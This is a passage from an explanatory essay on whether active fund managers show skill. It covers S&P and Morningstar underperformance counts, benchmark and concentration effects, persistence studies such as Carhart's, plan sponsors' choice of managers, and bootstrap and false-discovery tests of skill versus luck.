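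The 38 per cent figure might be the best evidence of good judgement in any of these counts, but Morningstar points out that active bond funds tend to take more credit risk than index funds, meaning that they lend more to borrowers who may not repay. Those borrowers pay higher interest, so a fund that lends to more of them will usually beat its benchmark when few of them default, even if its manager predicted nothing. A passive portfolio with the same credit risk would have earned the extra interest too, so that interest isn't alpha.

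The results of different bond categories fit this explanation. In 2024, long-dated bonds from risky companies returned 8.5 percentage points more than those from safer companies. Only 12 per cent of funds that bought short- and medium-term bonds from safe borrowers trailed their benchmarks that year, perhaps because they also held some riskier bonds, as Ganti and colleagues suggest. Funds that buy government bonds have much less room to hold riskier ones, and 94 per cent of general government funds trailed in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 77 per cent of general government funds trailed, compared with an average of 38 per cent across bond categories.

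Bond managers' results also change too quickly for skill to be the main cause. On average across categories, 41 per cent of bond funds trailed their benchmarks in 2024, 70 per cent in 2025 and 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. Over longer periods, their results look much more like those of equity funds. In *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, Larry Swedroe, an investment writer who favours index funds, reports from S&P's 20-year results to the end of 2025 that about 85 per cent of funds in the median bond category trailed after fees.

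### How the benchmark changes the count

The share of funds that trail the market can depend heavily on the benchmark. Ganti and colleagues reported that 64 per cent of all active American equity funds trailed the S&P Composite 1500, which includes companies of all sizes, in the first half of 2025. When they compared funds with an index for the size of company each buys, 54 per cent of large-cap funds trailed, as did 25 per cent of mid-cap funds, 22 per cent of small-cap funds and 55 per cent of funds that buy companies of all sizes. Across these four groups, which together contain the same 2,201 funds, 43 per cent trailed.

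The 1500 index moves mostly with the largest companies, which did much better than small ones in that period. A fund that bought small companies was bound to look bad next to it, whichever ones its manager chose. S&P matches fund categories to benchmarks to prevent this, but managers don't always stay within their category.

Small-cap managers often hold some larger companies. In the first half of 2025, the S&P 500 returned 6.2 per cent and the S&P SmallCap 600 lost 4.5 per cent. A small-cap manager with a tenth of her money in large companies would have gained about 1.1 percentage points on her benchmark, more than enough to cover six months of fees. In the first half of 2026, small companies returned 24 per cent and large ones 10 per cent, so the same holding would have put her 1.4 points behind. Between those two half-years, the share of funds behind their benchmark rose from 22 to 69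 per cent for small-cap funds and from 25 to 74 per cent for mid-cap funds.

Ganti and colleagues suggest these tilts as a likely explanation but didn't measure how much of each fund was in larger companies. Tilts can't be the only influence. InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of mid-cap funds trailed over the whole of 2025, even though large companies beat medium-sized ones by 10 points. Still, a change from 22 to 69 per cent in a year is weak evidence about whether small-cap managers can value small companies.

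Morningstar compares active funds with real index funds, which can also distort counts. Its global real estate category includes funds that invest only outside the United States and funds that invest worldwide. The index funds lean towards the first type, so the active funds' success rate depends on whether American property does better than foreign property. That rate was 74 per cent over the year to June 2026 and 14 per cent a year earlier.

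Adjusting for risk, as Jensen did, can also change the count, although S&P's method may differ from his. Over the 15 years to June 2025, 88 per cent of large-cap funds trailed the S&P 500 on plain returns and 98 per cent did on risk-adjusted returns. The adjustment made almost no difference for small-cap funds, with 85 per cent behind their benchmark on plain returns and 84 per cent on adjusted ones.

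### When a few companies earn most of the return

An index such as the S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so a few very large companies can determine its return. In 2024 only 28 per cent of the companies in the index beat it, and the top five accounted for 45 per cent of its return. The Star Tribune's *The case for active management when so few outperform the S&P 500* reports that in 2025 less than 5 per cent of the holdings produced more than 71 per cent of the return.

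When a few companies earn far more than the rest, most managers can trail the index even without any costs or mistakes. Suppose a market has ten companies of equal size. Nine return 5 per cent and one returns 65 per cent, so the index returns 11 per cent. If each manager picks two companies at random, a fifth of the managers will hold the best performer and earn 35 per cent, and the rest will earn 5 per cent. The average manager matches the index, but 80 per cent trail it.

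Among real large-cap funds, the extreme results tend to be losses, unlike in the example, where a few funds win by a lot. Ganti found that the average 2025 return of large-cap core funds, which buy a broad range of large companies, was below the middle fund's return because the worst funds pulled the average down. A more likely explanation for why most funds trail the index is that many managers held less of the largest companies than the index did. S&P's analysts say this is common, and it would leave most funds behind when those companies do well.

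Many of the funds that lose to the index in a given year may do so because of one shared decision, to hold less of the largest companies, so their losses may not be independent. That decision was costly over 2024 as a whole. But in the third quarter, 66 per cent of companies beat the index and the top five supplied only 10 per cent of its return, so a manager who held less of them would have had a much easier time.

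### How much winners gain and losers lose

Morningstar and S&P both count a fund that barely outperforms the same as one that outperforms by a wide margin. For large-cap funds, this makes active management look better than it was. Morningstar found that, over ten years, the surviving large-cap funds that trailed index funds tended to do so by more than the winners beat them. Funds that hold a broad mix of high-quality American bonds showed the reverse.

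A count gives a fund with $10 million the same weight as one with $10 billion, so most funds can trail an index even when the average dollar invested in them beats it. In the year to June 2025, 73 per cent of large-cap funds trailed the S&P 500, which returned 15.2 per cent. The average fund returned 13.3 per cent, but the average dollar in these funds returned 15.5 per cent. The difference was greater for large-cap core funds in 2025. About 82.5 per cent of them trailed the index, which gained 18 per cent, but the average dollar in them gained 19.7 per cent.

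Ganti suggests that larger funds may benefit from economies of scale or better information. That is hard to reconcile with Berk and Green's assumption that a manager's advantage shrinks as her fund grows, although a year or two of strong returns from the largest companies could also explain the larger funds' results. The average dollar did not keep its lead over longer periods. In the ten years to June 2025, the average dollar in large-cap funds returned 12.5 per cent a year, compared with 13.7 per cent for the index. This 1.2-point gap is roughly twice the difference in average expenses that Elm Wealth reported between active and index funds.

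Among large-cap value funds, which buy companies whose shares look cheap, 89 per cent trailed their benchmark over those ten years, but the average dollar invested in them trailed by only half a percentage point a year. Morningstar compared such funds with actual index funds over the decade to June 2026 and found that both returned 11.7 per cent a year. In the large-growth category, which holds companies that investors expect to grow quickly, index funds beat active funds by 2.0 percentage points a year.

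For step 4, these distances matter more than the number of losers. If a manager trails the index by 0.1 points in each of nine years and beats it by 10 points in the tenth, a yearly count gives her nine failures and one success, but her results add up to 9.1 points ahead of the index.

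## Whether winning managers keep winning

Every year, some funds would beat the index even if their managers chose shares at random, so a count of winners can't separate good managers from lucky ones. The usual test is whether the same funds win again, because skill, unlike luck, should carry over from one year to the next. Economists call the tendency of past winners to keep winning "persistence", and step 3 of the argument is that there is little of it.

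To judge persistence, we need to know how often winners would repeat by luck alone. If each year's ranking were a fresh random draw, a fund in the top half would have a 6.25 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of staying there for four more years. A fund in the top quartile (the best quarter) would have the same chance (0.25²) of staying there for two more years, and a 0.39 per cent chance, or 1 in 256, of staying for four.

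Long winning runs are also rare for skilled managers. Suppose a manager beats the typical fund by an average of 1 percentage point a year, and luck moves her yearly result with a standard deviation of 4 points. She will finish in the top half in about 60 per cent of years and in the top quartile in about 34 per cent. After a year in the top half, her chance of staying there for four more years is about 13 per cent. For the top quartile, it is about 1.3 per cent. A test that requires five top-quartile years in a row would miss almost all managers like her.

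### Why last year's best funds did well again

By the mid-1990s several researchers had found some persistence in fund performance over one to three years, which some credited to managers with "hot hands". Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested whether skill was the cause. He collected the returns of 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the third or so that had closed by the end. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year, then followed each group until the next sorting.

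The best tenth of funds in one year beat the worst tenth by about 8 percentage points in the next. Adjusting only for sensitivity to the market, as Jensen did, made almost no difference to this gap. On that measure, the best tenth had an alpha of 2.6 per cent a year after costs, and the worst tenth −5.4 per cent.

Carhart then compared the funds with a passive portfolio that matched more of their exposures. His model is

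r − r_f = α + b × MKT + s × SMB + h × HML + p × MOM + e

where r − r_f is the fund's return above the riskless rate, MKT is the market's return above that rate, and e is whatever the model leaves over. SMB is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. HML is the return on companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value minus the return on expensive ones. MOM, or momentum, is the return on the shares that rose most over the past year minus the return on those that did worst. Carhart estimated b, s, h and p from each group's returns, and α is the part that these four simple strategies can't account for.

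Momentum was the largest factor in the gap between the best and worst funds. Shares that have done well over the past year tend to keep doing well for a while, and the momentum strategy earned 0.82 per cent a month in Carhart's data. A fund's p measures how much its return moves with the return on that strategy. It was 0.29 for the best tenth of funds and −0.09 for the worst tenth. Multiplying the difference of 0.38 by 0.82 gives 0.31 points a month, almost half of the 0.67-point monthly gap between the two groups.

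The size, valuation and momentum of the shares the funds held explained 4.6 points of the 8-point gap in annual return between the best and worst tenths of funds. Differences in expenses explained 0.7 points, and differences in trading costs explained 1.0. Nearly all of the remaining 1.7 points came from the worst tenth. Only 0.1 points a year remained unexplained between the best tenth and the second-worst tenth.

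A manager who deliberately bought rising shares might deserve credit for the momentum gains, but Carhart thought most of the winners just happened to hold such shares. Their p was 0.18 in the year before they reached the top group and 0.14 in the year after they left it, so they weren't following a steady momentum strategy. Funds that seemed to follow one earned little more than the others and had a lower alpha after costs. Carhart estimated that buying and later selling a share cost a fund about 0.95 per cent of the share's value, and he concluded that trading costs used up the gains. Malkiel says much the same of short-run momentum.

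More than 80 per cent of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it each year. Chance alone would remove 90 per cent, so winners repeated only slightly more often than expected by chance. After the first year, the differences between the tenths had mostly disappeared, though the worst funds kept doing badly. Those funds charged 1.92 per cent a year in expenses, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 per cent for most others, and underperformed by about twice their reported costs.

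Carhart found the best evidence of skill when he ranked funds by their four-factor alpha over three years instead of by their raw return over one. The top tenth had above-average returns for the next five years, and its funds had a 17 per cent chance of staying in the top tenth, compared with 10 per cent by luck. Their later alpha after costs was only about 0.03 percentage points a month, which Carhart couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. But these funds charged about 1.1 per cent a year, so they must have beaten the passive portfolio by at least that much before fees. Carhart called this "only very slight evidence" of skilled managers, partly because he used the same model to choose the funds and to judge them, so an error that overstated a fund's alpha in one period would also overstate it in the next.

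Even the persistence that Carhart explained away may have been temporary. Choi and Zhao (2021) repeated his test in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample* and found that the persistence disappeared outside his sample. Other researchers still find persistence with different measures. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic adjusted each fund's alpha for the results of its benchmark and of similar funds, and reported that the winners they identified stayed ahead for 36 months. Comparing similar funds should remove some of the gains shared across an investing style, so their result deserves some weight.

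### The results for 2025

S&P's analysts publish a yearly study of persistence, the *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, alongside SPIVA. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues ranked funds against others in the same category for each calendar year up to 2025. The table gives their results for large-cap funds as counts, next to the average counts that independent random draws would produce.

| Starting group | Funds at the start | Expected to stay by luck | Stayed through 2025 |
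| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top quartile of 2021 | 164 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Top half of 2021 | 334 | 21 | 15 |
| Top quartile of 2023 | 173 | 11 | 50 |
| Top half of 2023 | 338 | 85 | 167 |

The zero in the first row isn't strong evidence that managers lack skill, because luck alone would produce it slightly more than half the time. If all 164 managers had been as skilled as the one in the earlier example, it would still have happened about one time in eight. The second row isn't strong evidence either, because a shortfall of six funds is well within ordinary random variation, though Ganti and colleagues describe 4.5 per cent as worse than random and as a sign that success is mostly luck.

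About 29 per cent of the funds in the top quartile in 2023 stayed there for two more years, against the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. In the same three-year test a year earlier, none did. Managers' skill can't have changed that much in a year, so something else must explain the difference.

In the yearly results behind the first row, 33 of the 164 top-quartile funds of 2021 were still in the top quartile in 2022, close to the 41 expected by chance. All 33 dropped out in 2023. If each had had an independent one-in-four chance of staying, the probability of this would have been less than 1 in 10,000. This suggests that the 33 funds had something in common that helped them in 2021 and 2022 and hurt them in 2023.

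### Styles that go in and out of favour

The shared factor is probably investment style, such as a preference for cheap or fast-growing companies. Funds that follow the same style stay near the top together when it does well for several years, then fall together when it stops working. A large-cap fund that held a lot of the few companies behind the S&P 500's gains in 2024 and 2025 could have repeated its success without making any new decisions.

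The reversal is clearest among small-cap funds. Of the 113 funds that Ganti and colleagues ranked in the top quartile for 2016–20, only 3 stayed there in 2021–25, and 66, or 58 per cent, fell to the bottom quartile. By luck, about a fifth would have landed in each quartile, allowing for funds that closed or changed style. Of the funds that began in the bottom quartile, 31 per cent rose to the top quartile and none stayed in the bottom one.

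Coin tosses don't behave like this, because a coin that has landed heads is no more likely to land tails next time. A manager whose style has gone out of favour may be just as good as before at telling which of two similar companies is worth more. Or her earlier success may have come only from her style being in favour. It's impossible to tell which from rankings within a category as broad as "small companies".

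Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith's *Europe Persistence Scorecard* found more persistence from year to year in Europe. About 16 per cent of the share funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there through 2025, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. Citing Carhart, they suggest that momentum may be part of the reason, since it had done very well over the preceding five years. Over longer periods the European results look more like the American ones. Of the share funds in the top quartile for 2016–20, 12 per cent stayed there for the next five years and 36 per cent fell to the bottom.

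American high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, are an exception. Of the 38 in the top quartile for 2016–20, 18 were there again for 2021–25, while about 8 would be expected by chance. This could be due to skill or to steady differences in credit risk and fees. Ganti and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

### What happens to the worst funds

The scorecards also show that poor funds disappear more often. Among all American share funds, 23 per cent of the bottom quartile for 2016–20 merged or closed during the next five years, compared with 10 per cent of the top quartile. Among British share funds, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent.

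These closures are only partly evidence that losing funds keep losing, although Ganti and colleagues treat them that way. A fund may close after clients leave over its past returns, whether or not its next returns would have been bad. Only 5 per cent of the American bottom-quartile funds finished in the bottom quartile again. Carhart's evidence that losers keep losing is stronger, because he measured what the worst funds earned in the following year.

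Closures and style changes also distort the comparison with luck. Ganti and colleagues write that half of the winners in one five-year period should win again in the next if results are random, and that the real figures "fell well short of this mark". But a fund that has closed or changed its style can't win again. About 40 per cent of large-cap funds in the top half for 2016–20 repeated, 35 per cent fell to the bottom half, and the rest closed or changed style. Among those that S&P could still rank, 53 per cent repeated, which is about the rate expected from luck. For small-cap funds the figure was only 20 per cent, so the shortfall there was real, and style changes probably caused it.

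### Professionals who choose managers

Ordinary savers may chase past returns because they know little else about a fund. Pension plans and endowments know much more, because their investment committees usually hire consultants, send detailed questionnaires to candidate managers, interview a few finalists and sometimes visit their offices. If well-informed outsiders could recognize skill, these institutions should be able to find it.

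*The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers 3,400 plan sponsors from 1994 to 2003. The sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers did not beat them after being hired. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, summarises an earlier draft in which newly hired managers of American shares had excess returns of 12.0 per cent before they were hired and 0.7 per cent after. Goyal and Wahal also found that when a sponsor replaced one manager with another, keeping the old manager would have made no difference to returns.

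Other comparisons look worse for the sponsors. Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* covers a study by Stewart and others in which the previous year's star managers received almost twice as much new money as the laggards. The stars then trailed the laggards by 3.2 percentage points in the first year and by 1.9 points a year over three years. The magazine also reports that the fired managers in Goyal and Wahal's study had outperformed the hired ones after three years, which doesn't match the published finding of no difference.

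A later study, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023), had a better way of measuring what the sponsors had passed up. It examined 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017, and compared each hired manager with the others who offered the same kind of investment in the same region and year. The typical hired manager had about a 1 per cent chance of selection from this group. The hired managers had beaten the alternatives by a total of 3.71 percentage points over the three years before the decision, but trailed them by 0.93 points over the three years after it.

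Public pension plans accounted for all of that shortfall. Other sponsors' choices did about as well as the alternatives, so their research did not improve returns. Personal connections explain some of the choices. A manager with a link to someone at the sponsor was about 18 per cent more likely to be hired than one without, and connected managers performed no better afterwards.

Goyal and colleagues also found 183 decisions for which they could identify the other finalists, usually two. These are the closest comparisons, because the committee had examined every candidate in detail. The winners had beaten the other finalists by 2.82 points over the previous three years but trailed them by 0.31 points over the next three, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size. Swedroe cites research by Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez that found no evidence that consultants' recommendations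 add value.

These studies test whether sponsors can recognise skilled managers, not whether skilled managers exist. A committee that relies heavily on three years of returns will mostly choose managers whose style has recently done well, and it may pass over better managers whose style has not.

### Whether investors' money hides the skill

Defenders of active management can reply that even skilled winners would stop winning, because investors send them money until their advantage is gone, as in Berk and Green's model. Some of the evidence fits this. Carhart's funds with the highest alphas later earned about enough to cover their costs, as the model predicts for skilled managers once new money has used up their advantage.

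The hiring studies also fit the model, in which managers with similar fees end up with similar returns before fees, however much they differ in ability. Goyal and colleagues measured returns before fees and found that hired managers charged about the same as the alternatives. A sponsor choosing among them would gain nothing even if it could identify the most able one.

Other findings fit the model badly. Inflows should turn a past winner into an ordinary fund, which has roughly a one-in-four chance of finishing in the bottom quartile, but 58 per cent of the small-cap winners ended up there. The model also predicts that money will leave bad funds until they stop trailing, but Carhart's worst tenth went on trailing by far more than its costs. Investors in those funds were evidently slow to leave.

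The reply also depends on returns falling as funds grow, and Reuter and Zitzewitz found little sign of this among mutual funds. Goyal and colleagues doubt that growth harmed the managers in their sample, because the typical new contract was only 0.1 per cent of the assets a manager already had. But a manager with an excellent record may win many contracts at about the same time, so the size of one contract doesn't show how much the manager's assets grew.

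In their own estimates, when a manager's assets doubled, its return over the next three years was about 1.2 points lower. That could be the effect Berk and Green describe. But the estimate compares each manager with itself at different times, and a manager's assets are usually largest just after a run of good years. If the run was luck, returns would fall back afterwards even if size did no harm.

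## Statistical tests that separate skill from luck

Fund rankings based on one to three years of returns mostly reflect luck, so a test of whether winners repeat can miss skill. Fama and French (2010) make this criticism of persistence studies in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* and use each fund's whole history instead. A whole history is better evidence, but it's rarely enough to separate skill from luck for a single fund.

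Researchers usually judge a fund's alpha by its t-statistic, which compares the alpha with the amount that luck could produce:

t = α × √T / σ

A fund's t-statistic is its average yearly alpha divided by its noise, multiplied by the square root of the number of years. Alpha is the fund's return above that of a passive portfolio with the same exposures, and noise is how much that difference varies from year to year. A manager with no skill gets a t-statistic above 2 only about 2.3 per cent of the time, so researchers often treat 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If the noise is 5 per cent a year, a manager with a true alpha of 1.25 per cent a year needs 64 years for her expected t-statistic to reach 2, and a manager with a true alpha of 2.5 per cent needs 16 years.

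Those figures assume the manager has average luck. Half of managers with an alpha of 1.25 per cent would still have a t-statistic below 2 after 64 years, and a manager would need about 129 years to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2.

Suppose 600 funds have ten-year records with annual noise of 5 per cent, and 100 of the managers have a true alpha of 1.25 per cent a year while the other 500 have none. About 11 skilled managers and 11 unskilled ones will have a t-statistic above 2. An investor who trusted the test would pick a lucky manager about half the time and would overlook about 89 of the 100 skilled ones.

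Real funds are harder to judge than these. In Fama and French's data, the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the estimate of a fund's alpha, averaged 3.4 percentage points a year. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites research by the economist Bradford Cornell, who attributes about 92 per cent of the differences in funds' performance to random noise.

### Simulating funds without skill

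By studying thousands of funds at once, researchers can test whether the results are more spread out than luck would make them, although this doesn't show which managers are skilled. The economist John Cochrane explains the idea in his teaching notes, *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, with two imaginary managers, one who earns exactly 5 per cent every year and one who loses exactly 5 per cent. Neither manager's return varies from year to year, so luck can't explain the gap between them.

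Real managers' returns do vary, and the variation over time shows how much luck could matter. If a fund's noise is 5 per cent a year, luck should move its ten-year average by about 5/√10, or 1.6 percentage points. For funds with the same noise and the same length of history, and with luck that is independent from fund to fund,

variance of estimated alphas = variance of true alphas + σ²/T

When the left side is larger than σ²/T, some funds must have true alphas that differ from the rest.

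Real funds have different histories and noise levels, and they often gain and lose together. Researchers therefore use a bootstrap, which means resampling the real data at random to see what luck can produce. Fama and French followed these steps:

1. They estimated each fund's alpha from its monthly returns, using either Carhart's four factors or the same model without momentum.
2. They subtracted that alpha from every monthly return. The fund kept its good and bad months, but its alpha over the whole period became exactly zero.
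3. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 months between January 1984 and September 2006, putting each month back after drawing it. Some months came up several times and others never did. Every fund got the same months.
4. They recalculated every fund's alpha and t-statistic from the drawn months and ranked the results.
5. They repeated the last two steps 10,000 times.

The simulated funds are built to have no skill, so the spread of their t-statistics shows the range that luck alone can produce. Researchers compare t-statistics instead of alphas because a fund with a short history or risky holdings can easily have a very large alpha by chance.

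In *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?* (2006), Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues had already used a version of this method on American share funds from 1975 to 2002. Among 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns, they expected luck to give 9 funds an alpha above 10 per cent a year after costs, but 29 did that well. Although the extra 20 are only about 1 per cent of the sample, the researchers concluded that a sizeable minority of managers pick shares well enough to more than cover their costs.

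In a 2005 working-paper version, Kosowski and colleagues estimated that skilled managers created about $1.2 billion a year for investors, while poor ones destroyed at least $1.5 billion. They found the skill mainly in funds that buy fast-growing companies, and more of it before 1990 than after. They reported that the best tenth of managers stayed ahead after costs, which contradicts Carhart.

### Skill before costs, and little after them

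Fama and French reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They first treated all the money in active American share funds as a single portfolio. Before expenses, its alpha was 0.13 per cent a year with three factors and −0.05 per cent with four, neither distinguishable from zero. After expenses, the figures were −0.81 and −1.00 per cent respectively. The market's return alone explained 99 per cent of the month-to-month variation in this portfolio's return, so the funds together held a portfolio very close to the market and charged about a percentage point a year for it.

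Even if the average is near zero, there could be good managers whose gains offset the losses of bad ones. The bootstrap tests for this. The table gives t-statistics from the three-factor model for the 3,156 funds that had reached $5 million in assets.

| Position in the ranking | Simulated funds with no alpha | Real funds after expenses | Real funds before expenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
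| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

The simulations for returns after expenses assume that every manager has just enough skill to cover her costs. Real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their passive portfolios by more than 3.3 per cent a year over their time in the sample, and most clients would have called their managers skilled. Yet in about 92 per cent of the simulations, the 90th-percentile fund did even better. Only the top 3 per cent of real funds did about as well as their simulated counterparts, and even they fell slightly short when the model included momentum.

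Before expenses, the real funds are more spread out than the simulated ones at both ends, so the best did better and the worst did worse than luck would explain. The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. The real 95th percentile was higher than the simulated one in 92 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent when the model included momentum.

To estimate how much skill this implies, Fama and French ran the simulations again and gave each fund a true alpha, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. They tried curves of different widths, and a standard deviation of 1.25 per cent a year best reproduced the real results. Anything from 0.75 to 1.75 was plausible if one accepts a one-in-five chance of error at each end. At a width of 1.25 per cent, about a sixth of managers have a true alpha above 1.25 per cent a year before expenses, and about 2.4 per cent have one above 2.5 per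 cent.

If luck moves a typical fund's estimated alpha by about 3.4 points a year, differences in true alpha with a standard deviation of 1.25 points widen the spread of estimates only to about 3.6 points. Fama and French could detect such a small difference because they had more than 3,000 funds.

Like S&P's figures, these returns before expenses are still net of trading costs, so a manager with a true alpha of zero has earned enough to cover those costs. Fama and French think this is a fair standard because a well-run index fund largely avoids trading costs.

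Fama and French's estimate of how much skill varies can also be used to work out roughly how many managers cover all their costs. The average fund's expenses were about 1.3 points a year, the difference between its alpha before and after expenses. On a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, about 15 per cent of managers have a true alpha above 1.3 points. Among funds with more than $250 million, skill on the winning side was scarcer, with a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. If those funds charged about 0.95 points, the average for all the money invested, about a tenth covered their costs. These figures are rough because expenses vary between funds, but they suggest that Fama and French went a little too far in writing that net alpha is negative for "most if not all" active funds.

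Investors can't easily benefit from the skilled tenth or so of managers, because the best past records belong to both skilled managers and lucky unskilled ones. Fama and French estimated that a portfolio of the top 3 per cent of funds had a true net alpha of about zero, or slightly less when the model included momentum. A portfolio of cheap index funds did equally well.

#### The test of Berk and Green's model

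Fama and French say their results reject most of the predictions of Berk and Green's model. The combined shortfall of active funds was already a problem for the model. The bootstrap results show that most individual funds also fell short, many by far more than bad luck could explain.

Fama and French found mixed evidence on fund size. The best large funds beat their benchmarks less convincingly than the best small ones, as expected if a manager's advantage shrinks as her fund grows. But the worst large funds were at least as bad as the worst small ones, even though investors should have left large funds with bad managers.

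The tests reject Berk and Green's claim that money flows bring net returns to zero, but the results before expenses support their assumption that managers differ in ability.

### Why similar data gave different answers

In their simulations, Kosowski and colleagues drew random months separately for each fund, while Fama and French drew the same random months for all funds. The difference matters when funds make the same bets. If half the managers own technology shares, a run of good months for technology makes them all look skilled. The 33 funds that all fell out of the top quartile in 2023 probably shared luck of this kind. Drawing months separately matches some funds' good months with other funds' bad ones, so the simulation leaves out periods when hundreds of funds are lucky together.

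In *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2017), Blake, Caulfield and colleagues applied both methods to the same British share funds from January 1998 to September 2008. The table gives their results before management fees for the 552 funds with at least eight months of returns. Each range contains the middle 90 per cent of the simulated results.

| Position in the ranking | Real funds | Range with separate months | Range with shared months |
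| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | −2.04 | −2.09 to −1.32 | −2.51 to −0.76 |
| Median | −0.06 | −0.11 to 0.11 | −0.82 to 0.82 |
| 95th percentile | 2.25 | 1.35 to 2.01 | 0.75 to 2.48 |
| 99th percentile | 3.08 | 1.77 to 3.06 | 1.43 to 3.36 |

Before fees, the best British managers did better than luck would explain under Kosowski and colleagues' method, but not under Fama and French's. After fees, no group of funds did so under either method.

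Blake and colleagues found that, when they resampled the same months for every fund, only about the bottom 30 per cent did significantly worse after fees than luck would explain. For the other funds, the test can't tell whether managers covered their costs or fell slightly short. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the vast majority of managers "were not simply unlucky, they were genuinely unskilled".

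Blake and colleagues also tested whether managers could time the market, which means holding more shares before the market rises and fewer before it falls. On average the managers did the reverse, and the losses cancelled most of their small gains from choosing shares.

The results depend on the period as well as the method. Fama and French applied their own method to Kosowski and colleagues' period, 1975–2002, and found stronger signs of skill than they had for 1984–2006. With Kosowski and colleagues' rules for choosing funds, the real 95th percentile beat 82 per cent of the simulations, compared with the more than 99 per cent that Kosowski and colleagues had reported. The figure was 68 per cent with Fama and French's rules, which keep funds with short histories. Alpha Architect's *Can mutual fund stars still pick stocks?* repeated Kosowski and colleagues' analysis and got similar results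 for their period, but found no stock-picking ability beyond costs for 2003–2017.

Fama and French suggest several reasons for the decline. Skilled managers may have lost their edge or moved to better-paid work at hedge funds, or an influx of mediocre managers may have made them harder to find. The older data may also make funds look better than they were. Another possibility, based on Grossman and Stiglitz's model, is that research by more traders made prices harder to beat, in which case the decline wouldn't mean that managers had become worse at analysing companies.

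### How often the tests are wrong

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) checked both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds had skill. They started with real funds' returns, removed every fund's alpha, and then gave an alpha to a few chosen at random, or in some trials to none.

Harvey and Liu found that Kosowski and colleagues' method often detected skill when no fund had any. With data from 1984–88, a test that should raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of trials did so in 8.5 to 23.2 per cent, depending on which part of the fund ranking was tested. With data from 1984–2018, a test that should raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time did so around 40 per cent of the time at some percentiles.

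Fama and French's method had the opposite problem: it often missed skill that existed. Harvey and Liu gave 5 per cent of the funds an alpha equal to 0.75 times their yearly noise. For a fund with 5 per cent noise, that is 3.75 per cent a year, three times the standard deviation of alpha that Fama and French estimated. The method detected skill in at most 15 per cent of trials.

Short-lived funds cause much of the difficulty. When Fama and French draw 273 months from the whole period, a fund that existed for only 23 months might get as few as 11 months of returns or as many as 42. Alphas estimated from 11 months can have very large t-statistics by chance. These inflate the top of the simulated ranking, so the real funds look ordinary by comparison. Extra months for other funds don't offset this, because a longer history reduces extreme values only a little.

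Harvey and Liu found that the method worked better if they kept only funds with at least 60 months of returns, although this could favour survivors. Alternatively, they keep funds with at least 12 months of returns and discard any simulated t-statistic that is implausible for that fund. With either correction, they place the evidence on real funds between the findings of the two original studies.

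Even the corrected method often misses skilled funds. Using only funds with complete histories over 1984–88, Harvey and Liu detected the skilled 5 per cent in at most 22 per cent of trials. When they doubled the number of skilled funds and gave them an alpha equal to their yearly noise, the detection rate reached at most 66 per cent. This happens because, in a large group, the luckiest unskilled managers look about as good as the skilled ones.

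Fama and French's failure to find many managers who beat their costs is therefore weak evidence that such managers don't exist. Their estimate of 1.25 per cent for the spread of true alpha doesn't have the same weakness, because it uses the whole ranking, including both ends. But it comes from simulations that include the same short-lived funds, and if those simulations overstate luck's contribution, the true spread of skill may be somewhat wider than 1.25 per cent.

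### False discoveries

Another way to allow for luck is to estimate how many funds have significant alphas only by chance. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) divides funds into three groups by their true alpha after expenses: skilled (positive), unskilled (negative) and zero-alpha.

The calculation uses each fund's p-value, which is the chance of a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the fund's own if its true alpha is zero. The p-values of zero-alpha funds spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of funds with large true alphas, positive or negative, bunch up near 0. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. Nearly all of those are zero-alpha funds, and about 400 more zero-alpha funds should have p-values below 0.5, which makes about 800 in total. If the test labels the top 5 per cent of zero-alpha funds as winners by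 mistake, about 40 of the 800 will be lucky winners. If it finds 46 winners, only about 6 of them are skilled.

Barras and colleagues estimated that 75 per cent of funds had zero alpha after expenses. They found a significant proportion of skilled funds before 1996 and almost none by 2006. LeCompte's summary of a March 2008 draft covering 2,076 funds gives the skilled share over the whole period as 0.6 per cent.

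A zero alpha after expenses means that the manager has earned back everything she charges, so this result doesn't prove that almost nobody has skill. In their 2008 version, Barras and colleagues describe the 75 per cent as picking shares well enough to cover their trading costs and other expenses, which they see as support for Berk and Green. On that reading, most managers have some skill and keep the gains from it, while Fama and French think most managers fail to cover their costs.

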